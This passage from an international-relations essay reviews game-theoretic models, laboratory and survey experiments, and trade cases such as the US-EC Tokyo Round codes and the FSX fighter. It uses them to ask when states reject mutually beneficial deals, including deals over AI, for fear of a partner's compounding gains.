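Even diffusion that is too slow to prevent the danger postpones it. At a diffusion rate of 4 per cent, the danger arrives in year 50 instead of year 22. Diffusion also makes B richer. At a rate of 10 per cent, B is 8.4 times its starting size after 30 years, compared with 5.7 times without diffusion.

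These figures assume that A's growth advantage stays the same however far ahead it gets, but gains may compound more strongly. Suppose each 10 per cent of lead adds another percentage point to A's yearly advantage. Diffusion must then close 10 per cent of the gap each year just to cancel this effect, and the diffusion rate needed to keep A below 1.5 rises from 4.6 to 14.6 per cent. If diffusion is slower than 10 per cent, the gap never levels off. Anyone assessing a deal over AI would therefore need to estimate both growth and diffusion.

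### When a longer future encourages conflict

In the growth example, B waits for A to overtake it. Real rivals would respond, and how they respond depends on how much they value the future. In Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma, states that care more about later rounds find cooperation easier to sustain. The opposite can hold when rivals compete by force and the winner of one round is stronger in the next. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modelled a multi-period conflict and found that waste increases with the value rivals place on the future, the rate at which their resources can grow, their initial resources, and the effectiveness of conflict.

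A simpler contest shows why patience and growth have this effect. Two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. Each does best by spending a quarter of the prize, or 25, because beyond that point another unit of arms costs more than it adds to expected winnings. Now suppose the prize pays 100 this year and 103 next year, and the rivals value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today. Winning is worth 193, so each spends 48. If the prize paid 150 next year, winning would be worth 235 and each would spend 59.

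*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives rivals the option to settle, which they lack in the 1996 model. In each period two sides dispute a prize, Y. Neither can bind itself to disarm, so each spends e on arms whether or not they fight. If equally strong rivals settle, they split the prize and face each other again in the next period. If they fight, the war destroys D of that period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then gets the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

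With δ as the discount factor, settling for good is worth (Y/2 − e) / (1 − δ) to each side. Fighting is worth (Y − D)/2 − e in the first period. After that it gives each side an even chance of the whole prize for ever, which is worth (Y/2) × δ / (1 − δ). Apart from the destruction, each side expects half the prize in every period whether it fights or settles, so those terms cancel in the comparison. Fighting is better if

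e × δ / (1 − δ) > D / 2

The left side is what each rival saves on arms after the war, which leaves the winner without a rival and the loser without resources to arm. The right side is each rival's share of the war's destruction. McBride and Skaperdas derive a condition for rivals of any strength, using the sum of both rivals' arms. It reduces to this one when their arms are equal.

Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms, and a war destroys 30. Fighting is better if 30 × δ / (1 − δ) exceeds 15, which happens when δ is above one third.

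| Discount factor | Value of settling | Expected value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 |
| 3/4 | 80 | 155 |

McBride and Skaperdas used the same numbers in a laboratory test, in which people chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue. The result is consistent with Axelrod's because his players can retaliate in the next round, while a player who loses a conflict in this game is out of it. The two rivals are identical, and a settlement gives them equal shares. So the fear that a rival will turn today's gain into lasting dominance can lead to conflict even when a settlement favors neither side.

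Growth affects this condition in the same way as patience. If the prize and the cost of arms both grow by a fraction g each period, δ(1 + g) replaces δ. With the numbers above, fighting is better when δ exceeds 0.33 if there is no growth, and when δ exceeds 0.17 if both double every period. Rivals who expect rapid growth will therefore behave like very patient rivals, which fits the 1996 finding that growth increases waste.

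If arms spending is fixed and war destroys a given fraction of the prize, a joint project can prevent this by enlarging the prize, which gives both sides more to lose. But when McBride and Skaperdas let the two sides choose their arms, spending rises in proportion to the prize, and the size of the prize no longer affects the choice between war and settlement. Spending also rises steeply with patience. If war destroys half the prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles arms spending. These numbers are implausible if taken literally, because each side would spend 2.4 times the period's prize at δ = 0.9 when arms are most effective. The version with fixed arms is probably the better guide to what governments could afford.

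A more important limitation is that war in this model does damage for only one period. If war also reduced the prize by D in every later period, fighting would be better only when e × δ exceeds D/2. A patient state would save more on arms but suffer the damage for longer, so patience would favour war much less. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a similar condition for two very patient states, at least one of which prefers war if war would destroy less than the two together spend defending the status quo. Two equal rivals that each spend 2 per cent of their output on arms would meet that condition only if a war permanently destroyed less than 2 per cent of their joint output, and a war between major powers would probably destroy far more.

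Governments have nevertheless reasoned this way. In a 1953 letter that Powell cites, President Eisenhower told his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed deterrence would work but worried about paying for it.

War may also end gains that depend on the other side's survival. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that dispute a resource and can trade only if they remain at peace. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable whatever their initial shares of the resource, even with negligible gains from trade. If war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can also keep the peace, but when those gains are small, peace may be stable only between countries of unequal size. Evenly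 matched countries spend more on arms, so each would save more by eliminating the other. Equality can therefore increase the temptation to fight, even though it kept B safe from coercion in the growth example.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

Gains from negotiation can also become power when states bargain over something that strengthens whoever holds it. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) uses territory as its main example. In each round of the model, state A proposes a division of the territory, and state B either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a concession now weakens B in all later bargaining.

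Suppose A and B each start with half the territory, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The discount factor is 0.9, and B would lose as much from a war as holding all the territory for one round is worth. A can take another 1 per cent of the territory in every round. B never fights, because each slice is small enough that giving it up is no worse than war, and after 50 rounds B has nothing left.

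If territory were valuable but added nothing to military power, A could demand 10 per cent at once, and B would concede it and lose nothing more. When territory brings power, B takes ten rounds to give up the same amount, because it considers how each concession will affect its later position. The link between gains and power thus makes B concede less in each round but leaves it worse off in the end.

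The outcome over many rounds depends on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning. If each point of territory adds only half a point to A's chance, A's demands shrink and the division settles with A holding 70 per cent. If each point adds two points, each slice is about 5 per cent larger than the one before, and after about 25 rounds B is too weak to refuse anything. Fearon relates the two cases to what scholars of war call defence dominance and offence dominance. He also shows that the general pattern holds even when A does not make all the offers. Under defence dominance, rivals that do not start too far apart end up with roughly equal shares, and under offence dominance, a side that starts well ahead eliminates or nearly eliminates the other.

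In Fearon's model, territory does not grow, but a gain still compounds if it increases power more than proportionally, because the extra power brings a larger gain in the next round. If the conversion of gains into power is weaker, the advantage levels off, much as it does with fast diffusion.

War does not occur in this model as long as the parties can divide the territory finely enough and the odds of winning change smoothly. It can occur if a small concession brings a sudden jump in power, and Fearon gives mountain ranges, rivers and strategic positions such as the Golan Heights as examples. Both sides would be better off if A could take the position and commit to not exploiting it, but B knows that A would then have an incentive to demand more. If B cares enough about the future, it will fight rather than give up the position.

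In Fearon's version, any jump in A's chance of winning, however small, can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell traced this to the assumption that war causes a fixed loss, which becomes negligible when states value the distant future almost as much as the present. If war instead destroys a fraction L of everything, now and later, the jump must be at least L / (1 − L) to cause war. That is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth, and a jump from no chance of winning to certain victory if it would destroy half.

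The growth example contains a jump of this kind, since A can coerce B only at a ratio of 1.5 or more. Without that assumption, the danger is harder to see. If A's chance of winning equalled its share of their combined size, it would rise from 50 to 64 per cent over the 30 years, or less than half a point a year. So B's strongest reason to refuse the project is the possibility that A will get far enough ahead that B's defences suddenly stop working.

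### The promise a stronger state cannot make

Rapid shifts in power create a commitment problem even when the object in dispute has no military value. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to war but know the guarantee would not last. Powell worked out how much a rising state can credibly promise.

Suppose A and B share 10 units a year and have a discount factor of 0.9, so present and future units are worth 100 in total. A war would destroy a fifth of this, leaving 80. B is stronger for now and has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 0.6 × 80, or 48, from fighting this year. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 25 per cent.

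To avoid war, A can give B at most all 10 units this year and promise it a share of later years. But next year A could expect 0.75 × 80, or 60, from a war, so B cannot believe a promise that would leave A with less. That leaves at most 40 for B, worth 36 today. A's best credible offer is therefore 46, which is 2 less than the 48 B expects from fighting now, so B starts a war that destroys 20. If B's chance of winning were going to fall only to 30 per cent, A could credibly offer 49.6, and B would accept.

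Under Powell's general condition, peace fails when the amount the rising state could get by force, after discounting, grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, A could expect 32 from a war this year and 60 from a war next year. The 60 is worth 54 after discounting, an increase of 22, which is more than the 20 saved by not fighting.

Powell found the same mechanism in three situations that earlier writers had treated separately: one state growing faster than another, a state gaining a strategic position by negotiation, and an advantage for whoever strikes first. In the third, a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) note that this makes the first-strike problem strategically equivalent to the usual explanation of preventive war, in which one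 side's economy or forces grow faster than the other's.

The condition concerns the change per period, so speed matters as much as size. A period is roughly the time B needs to notice a change and act on it. B can tolerate a slow decline because A can compensate B a little at a time, and B can still threaten war if the payments stop. In this respect, compounding that takes a generation to produce a lead is much less dangerous than compounding that produces the same lead between two rounds of negotiations.

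A state invited into a joint project can protect itself by refusing, without starting a war. A model in Powell's handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, is closer to that choice. A party in power decides whether to invest in something that would increase next year's resources but might also change its chance of staying in power. Suppose it has 100 units this year, and whoever is in power next year will have another 100. Spending 10 now would raise next year's 100 to 150.

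If the party has a 60 per cent chance of keeping power whatever it does, it expects 160 without the investment and 180 with it, so it invests. If the investment would strengthen the opposition and reduce that chance to 40 per cent, the party expects only 90 + 60 = 150 and refuses, although society would have gained 40. The party refuses whenever investing would reduce its chance to below about 47 per cent. The opposition would gladly promise to share the extra resources, but the party could not rely on it to do so once in power.

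Powell questioned how often such shifts occur. He found a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus suspiciously large, and a declining state should be able to offset part of it by moving resources from consumption to arms, much as Morrow argued about trade. The strongest statistical support he could cite came from American state governments, where parties likely to lose control made their policies harder to change. Legislative rules give the majority so much power that a few seats can shift control overnight. No such rules exist between countries, so it is less clear what would produce an equally abrupt change there.

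### When side payments solve the problem

In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon argued that relative gains block a mutually beneficial deal only if the states cannot commit themselves not to use their gains to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Tit-for-tat does not solve the commitment problem, because the shift in power may leave the weaker side unable to retaliate. Side payments could make such a division possible, and Fearon thought advocates of the relative-gains argument had not explained when it would be impossible.

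In the growth example, a suitable division would be for A to give B 1 per cent of its own size every year, so that both grow at 7 per cent. After 30 years each would be 7.6 times its starting size. A would give up some of its tenfold growth but still do far better than the 2.4 times its starting size it could reach alone.

B can also enforce this arrangement. If A stopped paying while the two were level, A would not become one and a half times as large as B until year 22 after the last payment. Even if B left the project at once and A still grew at 8 per cent, A would not reach that ratio until the ninth year. B would have time to arm or find allies, and A would know this when deciding whether to pay. The payments stay credible because they preserve the balance of power that lets B insist on them.

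The timing of the payments matters. If A instead promised one large payment in year 30, it would by then be 1.75 times as large as B and could refuse to pay. If the payments began in year 21, A could hold the ratio at 1.48 by handing over about 0.8 per cent of its size each year, but a single missed payment would push the ratio past 1.5. B should therefore insist on payments that begin before it needs them, in a form that adds to its strength and that A cannot take back.

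A can also compensate B by sharing know-how. If A shares enough for B to close 5 per cent of the gap each year, the ratio stays below 1.5 without any transfer of money. A can stop sharing new discoveries, but it cannot take back what B has already learned. Money is a worse substitute if A's advantage depends on people, data or equipment that B cannot buy.

Outside credit could help when the rising state is willing to pay but has too little to hand over now. In the example of the declining state, A could credibly offer 46 and B wanted 48, so a loan of just over 2 would prevent the war. Powell mentions capital markets and foreign aid as possible sources. But a lender has to believe that A will repay after becoming dominant, so credit helps only if A can make commitments to the lender that it cannot make to B.

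In McBride and Skaperdas's model, rivals can make any transfer they like, but no payment would prevent the conflict. They fight because they would otherwise have to keep arming against each other, and they lack an enforceable agreement to limit arms. Such an agreement would require trust or institutions that neither side could easily abandon. McBride and Skaperdas think that valuing the future more could also encourage states to build those institutions.

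A payment to a country may also fail to satisfy the people who govern it. Powell considered a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war than if it accepts a settlement. Suppose the faction keeps three quarters of the country's resources while in power and a quarter if it loses power. Its chance of staying in power is 50 per cent after a settlement and 90 per cent after a victory, and each side is equally likely to win the war. If war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of the resources at stake, no division satisfies both the faction and the other state, although the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement. To make a settlement possible, the opposition would have to promise the leaders a share after they lost office, and it could not commit itself to that either.

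Even when a workable division exists, the parties have to agree on it, and in Fearon's 1998 model, more patient states may hold out longer for better terms. With one set of payoffs and a yearly discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay in the slowest case is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63 per cent. With the same payoffs and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the average delay rises to five years and the chance of agreement within a year falls to 18 per cent. Growth has the same effect as patience here too. If every payoff grows by 5 per cent a year, a state with a discount rate of 10 per cent bargains as if its rate were about 5 per cent, and the average delay doubles.

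Fearon suspected that relative gains might block a deal only when states also have this kind of dispute over terms, since the right division would otherwise remove the problem. He allowed one alternative, in which states strongly dislike risk and do not know who will gain more. Compounding makes that alternative more plausible because it turns small forecast errors into large ones. If A's growth in the project turns out to be 9 per cent instead of the expected 8, A is 2.3 times as large as B after 30 years, while at 7 per cent it is only 1.3 times as large. A payment fixed at the start could easily be too small to protect B or so large that B overtakes A. Yearly payments based on the measured gap would avoid this, provided that both sides can measure the gap and that A adjusts the payments while B still has the power to object.

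## Laboratory and survey experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can set how likely a game is to continue and what the winner of a conflict takes into the next round, whereas they cannot rerun a negotiation between governments with a longer horizon. Experiments can also help separate the two possible sources of k in Grieco's formula: a desire to be ahead and a reasoned fear of what a stronger partner could do later. The laboratory games below mostly test the fear, while the surveys come closer to testing the desire.

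### When a longer future helps and when it hurts

Axelrod's claim that a longer shadow of the future encourages cooperation holds up well in the game he had in mind, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money against anonymous partners. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the same pairs would play again. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. Once students had played a few games, they cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no next round, 27 per cent when the chance of one was one half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters.

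A game that is likely to continue also lasts longer on average, and the length itself might make people cooperate more. Dal Bó therefore ran the other sessions with a fixed number of rounds, known to everyone and equal to the average length of the die games. In the first round, 35 per cent cooperated in four-round games, compared with 46 per cent in die games with the same expected length. By the last round of the four-round games, cooperation had dropped to 11 per cent, about the level of a one-round game.

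Students also responded to the exact payoffs. Two cooperators earned 75 points each and two defectors 45 in one version, compared with 65 and 35 in the other. A player who defected alone earned 100 in both. In theory, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is 0.45 in the first version and 0.54 in the second, so a one-half chance of continuing is enough only in the first. At that chance, both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds in the first version and 3 per cent in the second. The theory predicted the direction of this difference better than the level of cooperation, since even at a three-quarters chance both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds.

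McBride and Skaperdas also recruited at UCLA and used this experiment's continuation chances and partner rotation, but they changed what happens to the loser of a conflict. Their 72 students played in pairs and chose only once, at the start of each pairing, between "split" and "flip", neutral words for settlement and conflict. As in their model, the prize was 100 points a round and each player spent 30 on arms, so two players who split each kept 20 points a round. If either player chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner made 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 in that round and got nothing afterward.

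| Chance of another round | Choices to cooperate in Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma | Choices of conflict in McBride and Skaperdas's game | Pairs that settled in McBride and Skaperdas's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 27% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 27% | 63% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 38% | 66% | 8% |

Pairs settled much less often than individuals chose to, because both people had to choose settlement to avoid a conflict. At a three-quarters chance, a third of individual choices were still for settlement, but only one pair in twelve settled.

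The two results are consistent because a cheated player in the prisoner's dilemma can retaliate in the next round, while the loser of a conflict is out of the game. As the horizon lengthened, students from the same university cooperated less if a win brought lasting dominance and more if it did not.

Even in one-round games, where winning brought no future advantage and conflict cut each player's expected earnings from 20 points to 5, students chose conflict 27 per cent of the time. They may have enjoyed the gamble, wanted to beat someone or misunderstood the game. These reasons presumably applied at every game length, so the increase of almost 40 percentage points from that base is a better measure of the future's effect. After the experiment, 52 of the 72 students said that they had chosen conflict more often in longer games and explained why. Two thirds of them had followed the predicted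 pattern closely, compared with a fifth of the others. Some of the explanations may be hindsight, but a taste for winning alone would not easily explain the gap.

The evidence is weaker that conflict keeps increasing as the horizon grows. The difference between 63 and 66 per cent could easily be chance. In the session where the chance of continuing went up in steps, choices of conflict rose from 51 to 73 per cent as that chance went from one half to three quarters, but they stayed about level in the other two sessions. Some students may have avoided conflict because of the risk. At three quarters, a winner could expect 340 points over the whole match and a loser would end with −30, so someone who disliked risk might prefer an expected 80 from splitting.

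The rules also fixed several things that real rivals decide, including how much to arm. In *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), Smith, Houser and colleagues let subjects buy arms before choosing between cooperation and conflict. In some treatments, conflict destroyed more of the prize when the two sides had more arms. Cooperation was nearly a third higher in those treatments than when destruction did not depend on arms. Making arms cheaper also increased cooperation, because subjects bought more of them and conflict would then have destroyed more of the prize.

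In the model behind that experiment, the damage from conflict is permanent. If damage were permanent in McBride and Skaperdas's game, fighting would be no better than settling when the game had a one-half chance of continuing, but it would still be better at a three-quarters chance (110 points for fighting against 80 for settling).

### Refusing most of the prize

McBride and Skaperdas's players were equals until one of them won, but the commitment problem in a joint project arises because one partner may grow stronger while both keep to the agreement. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) built this problem into a bargaining game. Thirty-six students played under a short horizon, with a 0.3 chance of another round, and another 36 under a long horizon, with a 0.7 chance. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth one dollar, and player B accepted or refused.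 Refusing cost both players 20 cents and started a lottery, whose winner kept the resource for the rest of the match. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 per cent from the second round on.

Under the long horizon, B should refuse any first-round offer, even one of the whole dollar. If B refuses, it can expect 70 per cent of a resource that will last 3.33 rounds on average. That share is worth $2.33, or $2.13 after subtracting the 20 cents. If B accepts the whole dollar, its threat to fight will be much weaker, so A will need to offer only 24 cents a round from then on, and B can expect $1.56 in total. Under the short horizon, refusing is worth only 80 cents, and B does better to accept any first offer of about 73 cents or more.

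Students played the full set of matches twice. They knew the game better the second time, and their refusals of first-round offers were as follows.

| Share of the resource offered to B | Refusals, short horizon | Refusals, long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| At least half | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 per cent | 35% | 61% |

The difference is only suggestive across all offers (p = 0.08) but much clearer for generous offers, where the theory predicts the largest effect. Under the short horizon, A's average offer was 63 cents, about 10 cents too low, so B often had good reason to refuse. This helps explain the high refusal rate.

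The bottom row is the best evidence in these experiments for separating fear of a partner's later strength from a desire to be ahead. A player who wanted to be ahead of A in that round should have gladly accepted 70 cents or more out of a dollar. Under the long horizon, players refused 61 per cent of such offers. Players who thought ahead had a reason to refuse, since their advantage would be gone by the next round and A could not promise to stay generous. The horizon doesn't explain every refusal, because players also refused about a third of these offers under the short one. But the 26-point difference is roughly what one would expect if many people, but not all, fear a partner's later strength.

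The effect grew with experience. In the first set of matches, the overall refusal rates were almost identical, at 55 per cent under the short horizon and 54 per cent under the long one. Tingley also ran the long-horizon game with a university class, some of whom had just heard a lecture on repeated games. They were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse than classmates who had not yet heard it, although the difference was within the margin of error. The lecture had covered cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so students who copied its lesson would have refused less often.

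### What voters make of a partner's larger gain

Survey experiments, unlike the laboratory games, involve people's concern for their country. They usually describe a trade policy and vary who gains from it. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim 2017) illustrates the desire to be ahead with an eastern European folk tale. God offers the peasant Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks to lose an eye so that Ivan will lose both. In Grieco's formula, Vladimir would prefer this to no wish at all only if his k were above 1.

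Few Americans seem to object to a trade partner's gains when their own country also gains. In December 2013, Mutz and Kim gave a nationally representative sample of 2,350 people one of three versions of a trade policy: both countries gained jobs, the United States gained and its partner lost, or the reverse. Support was 69 per cent higher when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them. But when Americans gained jobs, support on a four-point scale was almost the same whether the partner gained (2.78) or lost (2.74). Respondents cared so little about the partner that only 22 per cent favoured a policy that would eliminate one American job and create a thousand abroad.

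A minority of respondents did want the partner to lose, which the averages don't show. Mutz and Kim found this preference among people who valued hierarchy between social groups, and among those who had said months earlier that trade increases one country's employment while reducing the other's. The second group may have been acting on that belief more than on a desire for the partner to lose, since someone who thinks jobs gained abroad are lost at home has a selfish reason to dislike those gains. Results also differed by country when Diana Mutz and Amber Lee compared Americans with Canadians. According to Political Science Now's *Political Scientists Ask How Much Is One American Worth*, Americans again supported the two kinds of deal about equally, while Canadians preferred the one in which both countries gained.

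It is hard to test for relative-gains concerns with a deal that puts foreigners out of work, because the deal may please people who want to be ahead and trouble people who dislike doing harm, and the two reactions could cancel out. A survey of 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China, separated these reactions. Some respondents read that lifting import limits would benefit both countries. Adding that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more than Americans lowered support by 0.71 on a seven-point scale. When the partner was an unnamed country, the same addition lowered support by 0.29, which could be due to chance.

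Other respondents in that survey read about new import limits that would help Americans and hurt the partner. Support was lower among those who also read that the partner's losses would be much larger than America's gains, by 0.57 when the partner was China and by 0.80 when it was unnamed. Respondents who cared mainly about the gap should have liked this version better. Many wrote that they did not want to make people suffer. In the middle of a trade war, then, Americans disliked seeing China gain more from a shared benefit, but they did not find a policy more attractive when China lost more from it. Their reaction to China's losses also counts against a simple version of the fear, since a poorer China would presumably be less dangerous.

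In older work that combined a survey with a prisoner's dilemma game, David Rousseau also found that concern for relative gains depended on the opponent, as well as on the person and the issue. He asked students at four American universities, and separately the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. The agreement was more popular with Russia or Canada as the partner than with China or Japan. Military danger alone cannot explain this, because Japan was an ally and Russia had the only nuclear arsenal comparable to America's. Respondents may have been thinking of economic competitors, or of which countries could make the most of a large gain.

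Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro varied the division of gains, the partner's wealth, and whether the partner was a friend or an enemy. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States gained less than a rich enemy. This fits Grieco's conditions for a high k (strong sensitivity to gaps in gains), and a constant desire to be ahead would not produce it. But the result may also reflect dislike of seeing an enemy do well. To isolate the fear of how a partner will use its gain, a survey would have to keep the partner and the gap the same and vary how easily the partner could turn its gain into military power or faster growth. The trade questions described here varied the partner and the division of gains, so respondents had to guess how easily the partner could do this.

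Fairness is a third possible motive, and a deal can satisfy it more easily than the other two. In a national survey for *Fair Share?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2021) found evidence that Americans consider a trade deal much more unfair when their own country comes out behind than when the other country does, a pattern they call asymmetric fairness. Grieco had expected a similar asymmetry in states. *Fair Play?* (2020), an earlier version of *Fair Share?*, reported that support for trade depends on both equality and equity (the principle that rewards should match contributions). The asymmetry may not hold for all Americans. Researchers whose work is summarised in Political Science Now's *Fairness According to Whom?* argue that Black Americans worry less than white Americans about falling behind other countries and put more weight on both sides benefiting.

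These motives call for different deals. An even split should satisfy someone who objects to unfairness, while someone with Vladimir's taste would want the partner to get less. Neither deal would reassure B in Tingley's game, who had reason to refuse even the entire resource because of what A could do in the next round.

### Students, voters and governments

Undergraduates playing for an average of $17 to $34 are in a very different position from a cabinet deciding whether to share a technology. Tingley accepts that leaders may behave differently and mentions earlier research in which different groups of people sought different information about a conflict. Conservatives also tend to support preventive action more than liberals do, and his students leaned liberal, so other groups might refuse more often overall. But he saw no clear reason why a longer horizon should affect officials and students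 in opposite ways. Practice strengthened the effect in his game, and in McBride and Skaperdas's game the students who could explain the logic followed it most closely. Governments employ people to do this kind of reasoning, so they may well act on it more consistently than students do.

Governments may not face the same choice as Tingley's players, who knew exactly what a conflict would cost and that B's chance of winning would drop by 40 percentage points after one round. Fighting also cost each player only 20 cents. Under the long horizon, that cost would have had to rise to about $1.33, or 40 per cent of everything the resource was expected to yield, before B had reason to accept even the whole dollar in the first round. A war between nuclear powers would probably cost more than that share. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a large, certain shift in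 power than about how often rivals will fight over one. It may apply more closely to a refusal to join a project, because a government can refuse without bearing the costs of war.

Leaders may also look less far ahead than their countries' interests require. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Tingley cites, thought that leaders' time horizons are hard to measure but tend to be short, especially in democracies, and that short horizons make leaders less inclined to act now against a future threat. A president with three years left in office may behave like a player in the short-horizon condition when a rival's lead will take a generation to matter. That restraint would disappear if gains compounded fast enough that the same president had to face the stronger rival.

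Voters do not negotiate agreements, but they can punish a government that signs an unpopular one, and the surveys are most useful as evidence of that pressure. Mutz and Kim's respondents seem likely to tolerate a deal that visibly helps their own country, and the 2018 survey suggests that an opponent could reduce support by pointing out that China would gain more. Both surveys concerned ordinary trade, where respondents could easily picture jobs or cheaper goods. With shared AI research, most people would depend on officials and experts to tell them what each side had gained and whether those gains could be turned into power. Public opinion on such a deal might then follow the judgement of officials, which surveys of the public cannot show.

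## Historical cases and trade statistics

A historical case counts as evidence for the relative-gains argument if a government rejected, limited or left a deal that would have benefited it, and did so because its partner would have gained more. Complaints about a lopsided deal are not enough, since the government may be bargaining for better terms, as Fearon warned, or protecting firms that would lose sales.

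Fear, haggling and protection can each lead A to refuse the deal that gives A 25 and B 60, but different things would change A's mind in each case.

| Why A refuses | If the offer were final | If B could not turn its gain into power | If A compensated the firms that would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of B's later strength | Still refuses | Signs | Still refuses |
| Holding out for better terms | Signs | Still holds out | Still holds out |
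| Protecting its own firms | Still refuses | Still refuses | Signs |

These tests have rough historical equivalents in cases where an offer improved, where the same two countries negotiated over goods of very different military value, or where officials recorded their reasons for objecting.

Liberman made the test harder to pass by pointing out that a government may watch a rival's gains closely out of concern for prosperity rather than security. If the world market has room for only two makers of large airliners, a new Japanese producer would cost American firms future profits, and the US government would object even if it cared only about national income. Liberman argued that earlier studies had mixed up the two motives and so exaggerated how much states fear one another's gains. The distinction matters in practice because money can make up for lost profits, while a state that fears coercion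 needs something that preserves its strength.

### Trade codes between allies

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his theory on a case where it should have done badly. He studied how the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, carried out codes on non-tariff barriers (obstacles to trade other than import taxes) that they had negotiated in the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979. The two sides were military allies, expected to trade with each other indefinitely, and had a standing organisation, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, to oversee the codes.

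The codes on customs valuation (how officials set the taxable value of imports) and import licensing worked fairly well in the 1980s. Cooperation was poorer on government procurement, where the two sides could not agree to open purchases of telephone and heavy electrical equipment; on technical standards, where they disagreed over whether to accept each other's product tests; and on subsidies, where they fought over subsidised farm exports.

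Grieco explained why some codes worked better than others mostly by elimination. The United States and the European Community had signed all of them, with the same shadow of the future and much the same institutions, so none of these factors could account for the difference. He concluded that the Community had held back where it expected the Americans to gain more.

Cheating is not fully ruled out as an explanation, because it was easier to detect under some codes than under others. An importer can challenge the figure in a customs valuation, but a ministry that picks a domestic supplier can always say that it preferred the quality. Neoliberals would therefore also expect the customs valuation code to work better than the procurement code.

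European officials preparing for the talks on standards seem to have reasoned mainly about their own returns. They weighed the exports that a code would bring against losing the Community's right to set standards that discriminated against outsiders. They also thought much depended on whether the code would bind American states and cities. A federal government that cannot bind its states offers less market access than it receives, and any government making concessions in return would object to that, whether or not it feared the United States.

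The procurement dispute was still unresolved when the Congressional Research Service (1993) set out its main issues. A Community directive let public utilities discriminate against foreign bids with less than 50 per cent European content, and gave a 3 per cent price preference to local bids that met that share. If an American firm bid 98 for a contract and a qualifying European firm bid 100, the European firm would win and the utility would pay 2 more than it had to. The Community was therefore giving up savings, which is the test's first requirement.

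The Community's reasons for refusing are less clear. It wanted the code to cover privately owned American telephone and energy companies, as well as purchases by state and local governments. Both demands would have given European firms more business. In 1994 the two sides extended the code to many state and local purchases and to electrical utilities, but not to telephone equipment. The Community agreed once it had a better offer, as a government holding out for terms would. Grieco could reply that the wider coverage also made the gains more balanced.

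Evidence that governments feared coercion is harder to find. Western Europe relied on American troops for its defence, and buying a few more American turbines seems unlikely to have endangered it. National telephone monopolies had long bought from favoured domestic suppliers, so those suppliers had a strong reason to lobby against opening the market. Milner, who reviewed Grieco's book, faulted the whole literature on cooperation for neglecting domestic politics, and that neglect matters for procurement. Liberman's objection holds up well here. Grieco probably showed that governments care how a deal divides the gains, but not that they care because of the danger of war.

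### Fighters, satellites and televisions

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines American policy towards Japan at the end of the 1980s. Japan was a close ally, but its firms had overtaken American ones in several branches of electronics. According to Amelia Porges, a former American trade lawyer, "revisionist" views of the relationship with Japan became respectable and even mainstream in Washington in 1989. Two of Mastanduno's three cases played a large part in that year's debate.

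The FSX was a fighter that Japan had hoped to build by itself. Under American pressure, Japan agreed instead to develop the plane with the United States, basing it on the American F-16. The Defense and State Departments supported the agreement for the sake of the alliance. The Commerce Department and many members of Congress warned that Japanese firms would use what they learned to build civilian aircraft and compete with Boeing. In April 1989 President George H. W. Bush kept the agreement but tightened its terms. American firms would get about 40 per cent of the production work, and the United States would withhold the source code for the plane's flight controls. Congress voted for further restrictions, Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

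Supporters and critics of joint development disagreed as much about what Japan would do without a deal as about the deal itself. Supporters thought Japan would build its own fighter, so refusing would deny it little and American firms would lose their share of the work. Many critics thought Japan would buy F-16s off the shelf if Washington held firm. In that case, joint development gave Japan know-how it would otherwise have lacked and gave American firms less work than a plain sale.

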